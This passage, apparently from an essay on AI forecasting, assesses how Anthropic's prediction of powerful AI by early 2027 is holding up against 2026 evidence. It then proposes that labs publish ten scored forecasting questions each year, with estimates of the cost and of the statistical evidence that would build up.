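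The prediction is still open, and Anthropic's leaders have since given later dates. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Clark saw a chance of at least 60% that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Under Greenblatt's schedule, AI could do this by February 2027. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, said "We are not there yet." That month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if current trends lasted "only a year or two longer", which points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

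Progress then sped up. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and METR's November report on Anthropic supported him. The AI Futures Project later drew a 1.7-fold speed-up in AI progress from that report, and Greenblatt had estimated that a speed-up of that size would require engineers to be about ten times as fast. The schedule he attributed to Anthropic implies roughly a tenfold engineering speed-up for November, since it has a fivefold speed-up in September and full automation in December. In a note to the forum version of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he had given a tenfold speed-up by the end of 2026 only about a 15% chance. The conversion from AI progress to engineering speed is rough, and in August Kokotajlo thought programmers were only twice as fast. But 2026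 has probably looked more like Anthropic's forecast than like Greenblatt's.

Anthropic has since made its deadline harder to meet. Gangwar (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, that the company had moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new model to improve later ones. Greenblatt's schedule has powerful AI finishing training by early March, but training a leading model usually takes months.

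The prediction will therefore probably fail, though by much less than Greenblatt expected. If it does, Anthropic may say that it slowed down on purpose. That would be a reasonable explanation, but the 2025 prediction made no exception for a slowdown, so it should still count as a miss.

### Ten questions a year

Suppose a lab with ten researchers does not want outsiders to define its predictions. Each January it chooses ten questions that will resolve by December. Five are about how public models will do on tests in the lab's own field, three come from an outside survey, and two are about regulation. The lab publishes each researcher's probabilities and their average, and asks someone outside the lab to judge how each question resolved. If a question is too sensitive to publish, the lab lists a numbered, sealed entry in its place.

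| Task | Hours per year |
|---|---|
| Write ten questions and have an outsider check them | 10 |
| Ten people answer ten questions, at five minutes each | 8 |
| Resolve and score the questions | 5 |
| Publish the results and answer readers | 12 |
| **Total** | **35** |

These are guesses, but even twice as many hours would be only about 0.4% of the lab's working year.

The lab would collect 100 individual forecasts a year but only ten outcomes, so its record would grow slowly. Suppose the true probability is 80% on every question, the lab's average forecast matches it, and a rival forecasts 60%. Ten independent questions would provide an expected 1.3 bits or so of evidence, or odds of about 2.5 to 1 in the lab's favour, but the first year's results would still have a 32% chance of favouring the rival. After five years the expected evidence would reach about 100 to 1. If the true probability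 and the lab's forecast were 70% instead, it would reach only about 3 to 1 in that time.

Choosing better questions helps more than spending longer on each answer. Suppose the lab finds three questions on which it says 60% and its critics say 20%, and keeps seven on which it says 70% and they say 60%. If the lab's probabilities are right, one year of results should provide on average about 1.9 bits of evidence in its favour, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 3.7 to 1. Nearly 90% of that evidence would come from the three questions with large gaps. The lab can find such questions by asking its critics for their probabilities before it settles on the list.
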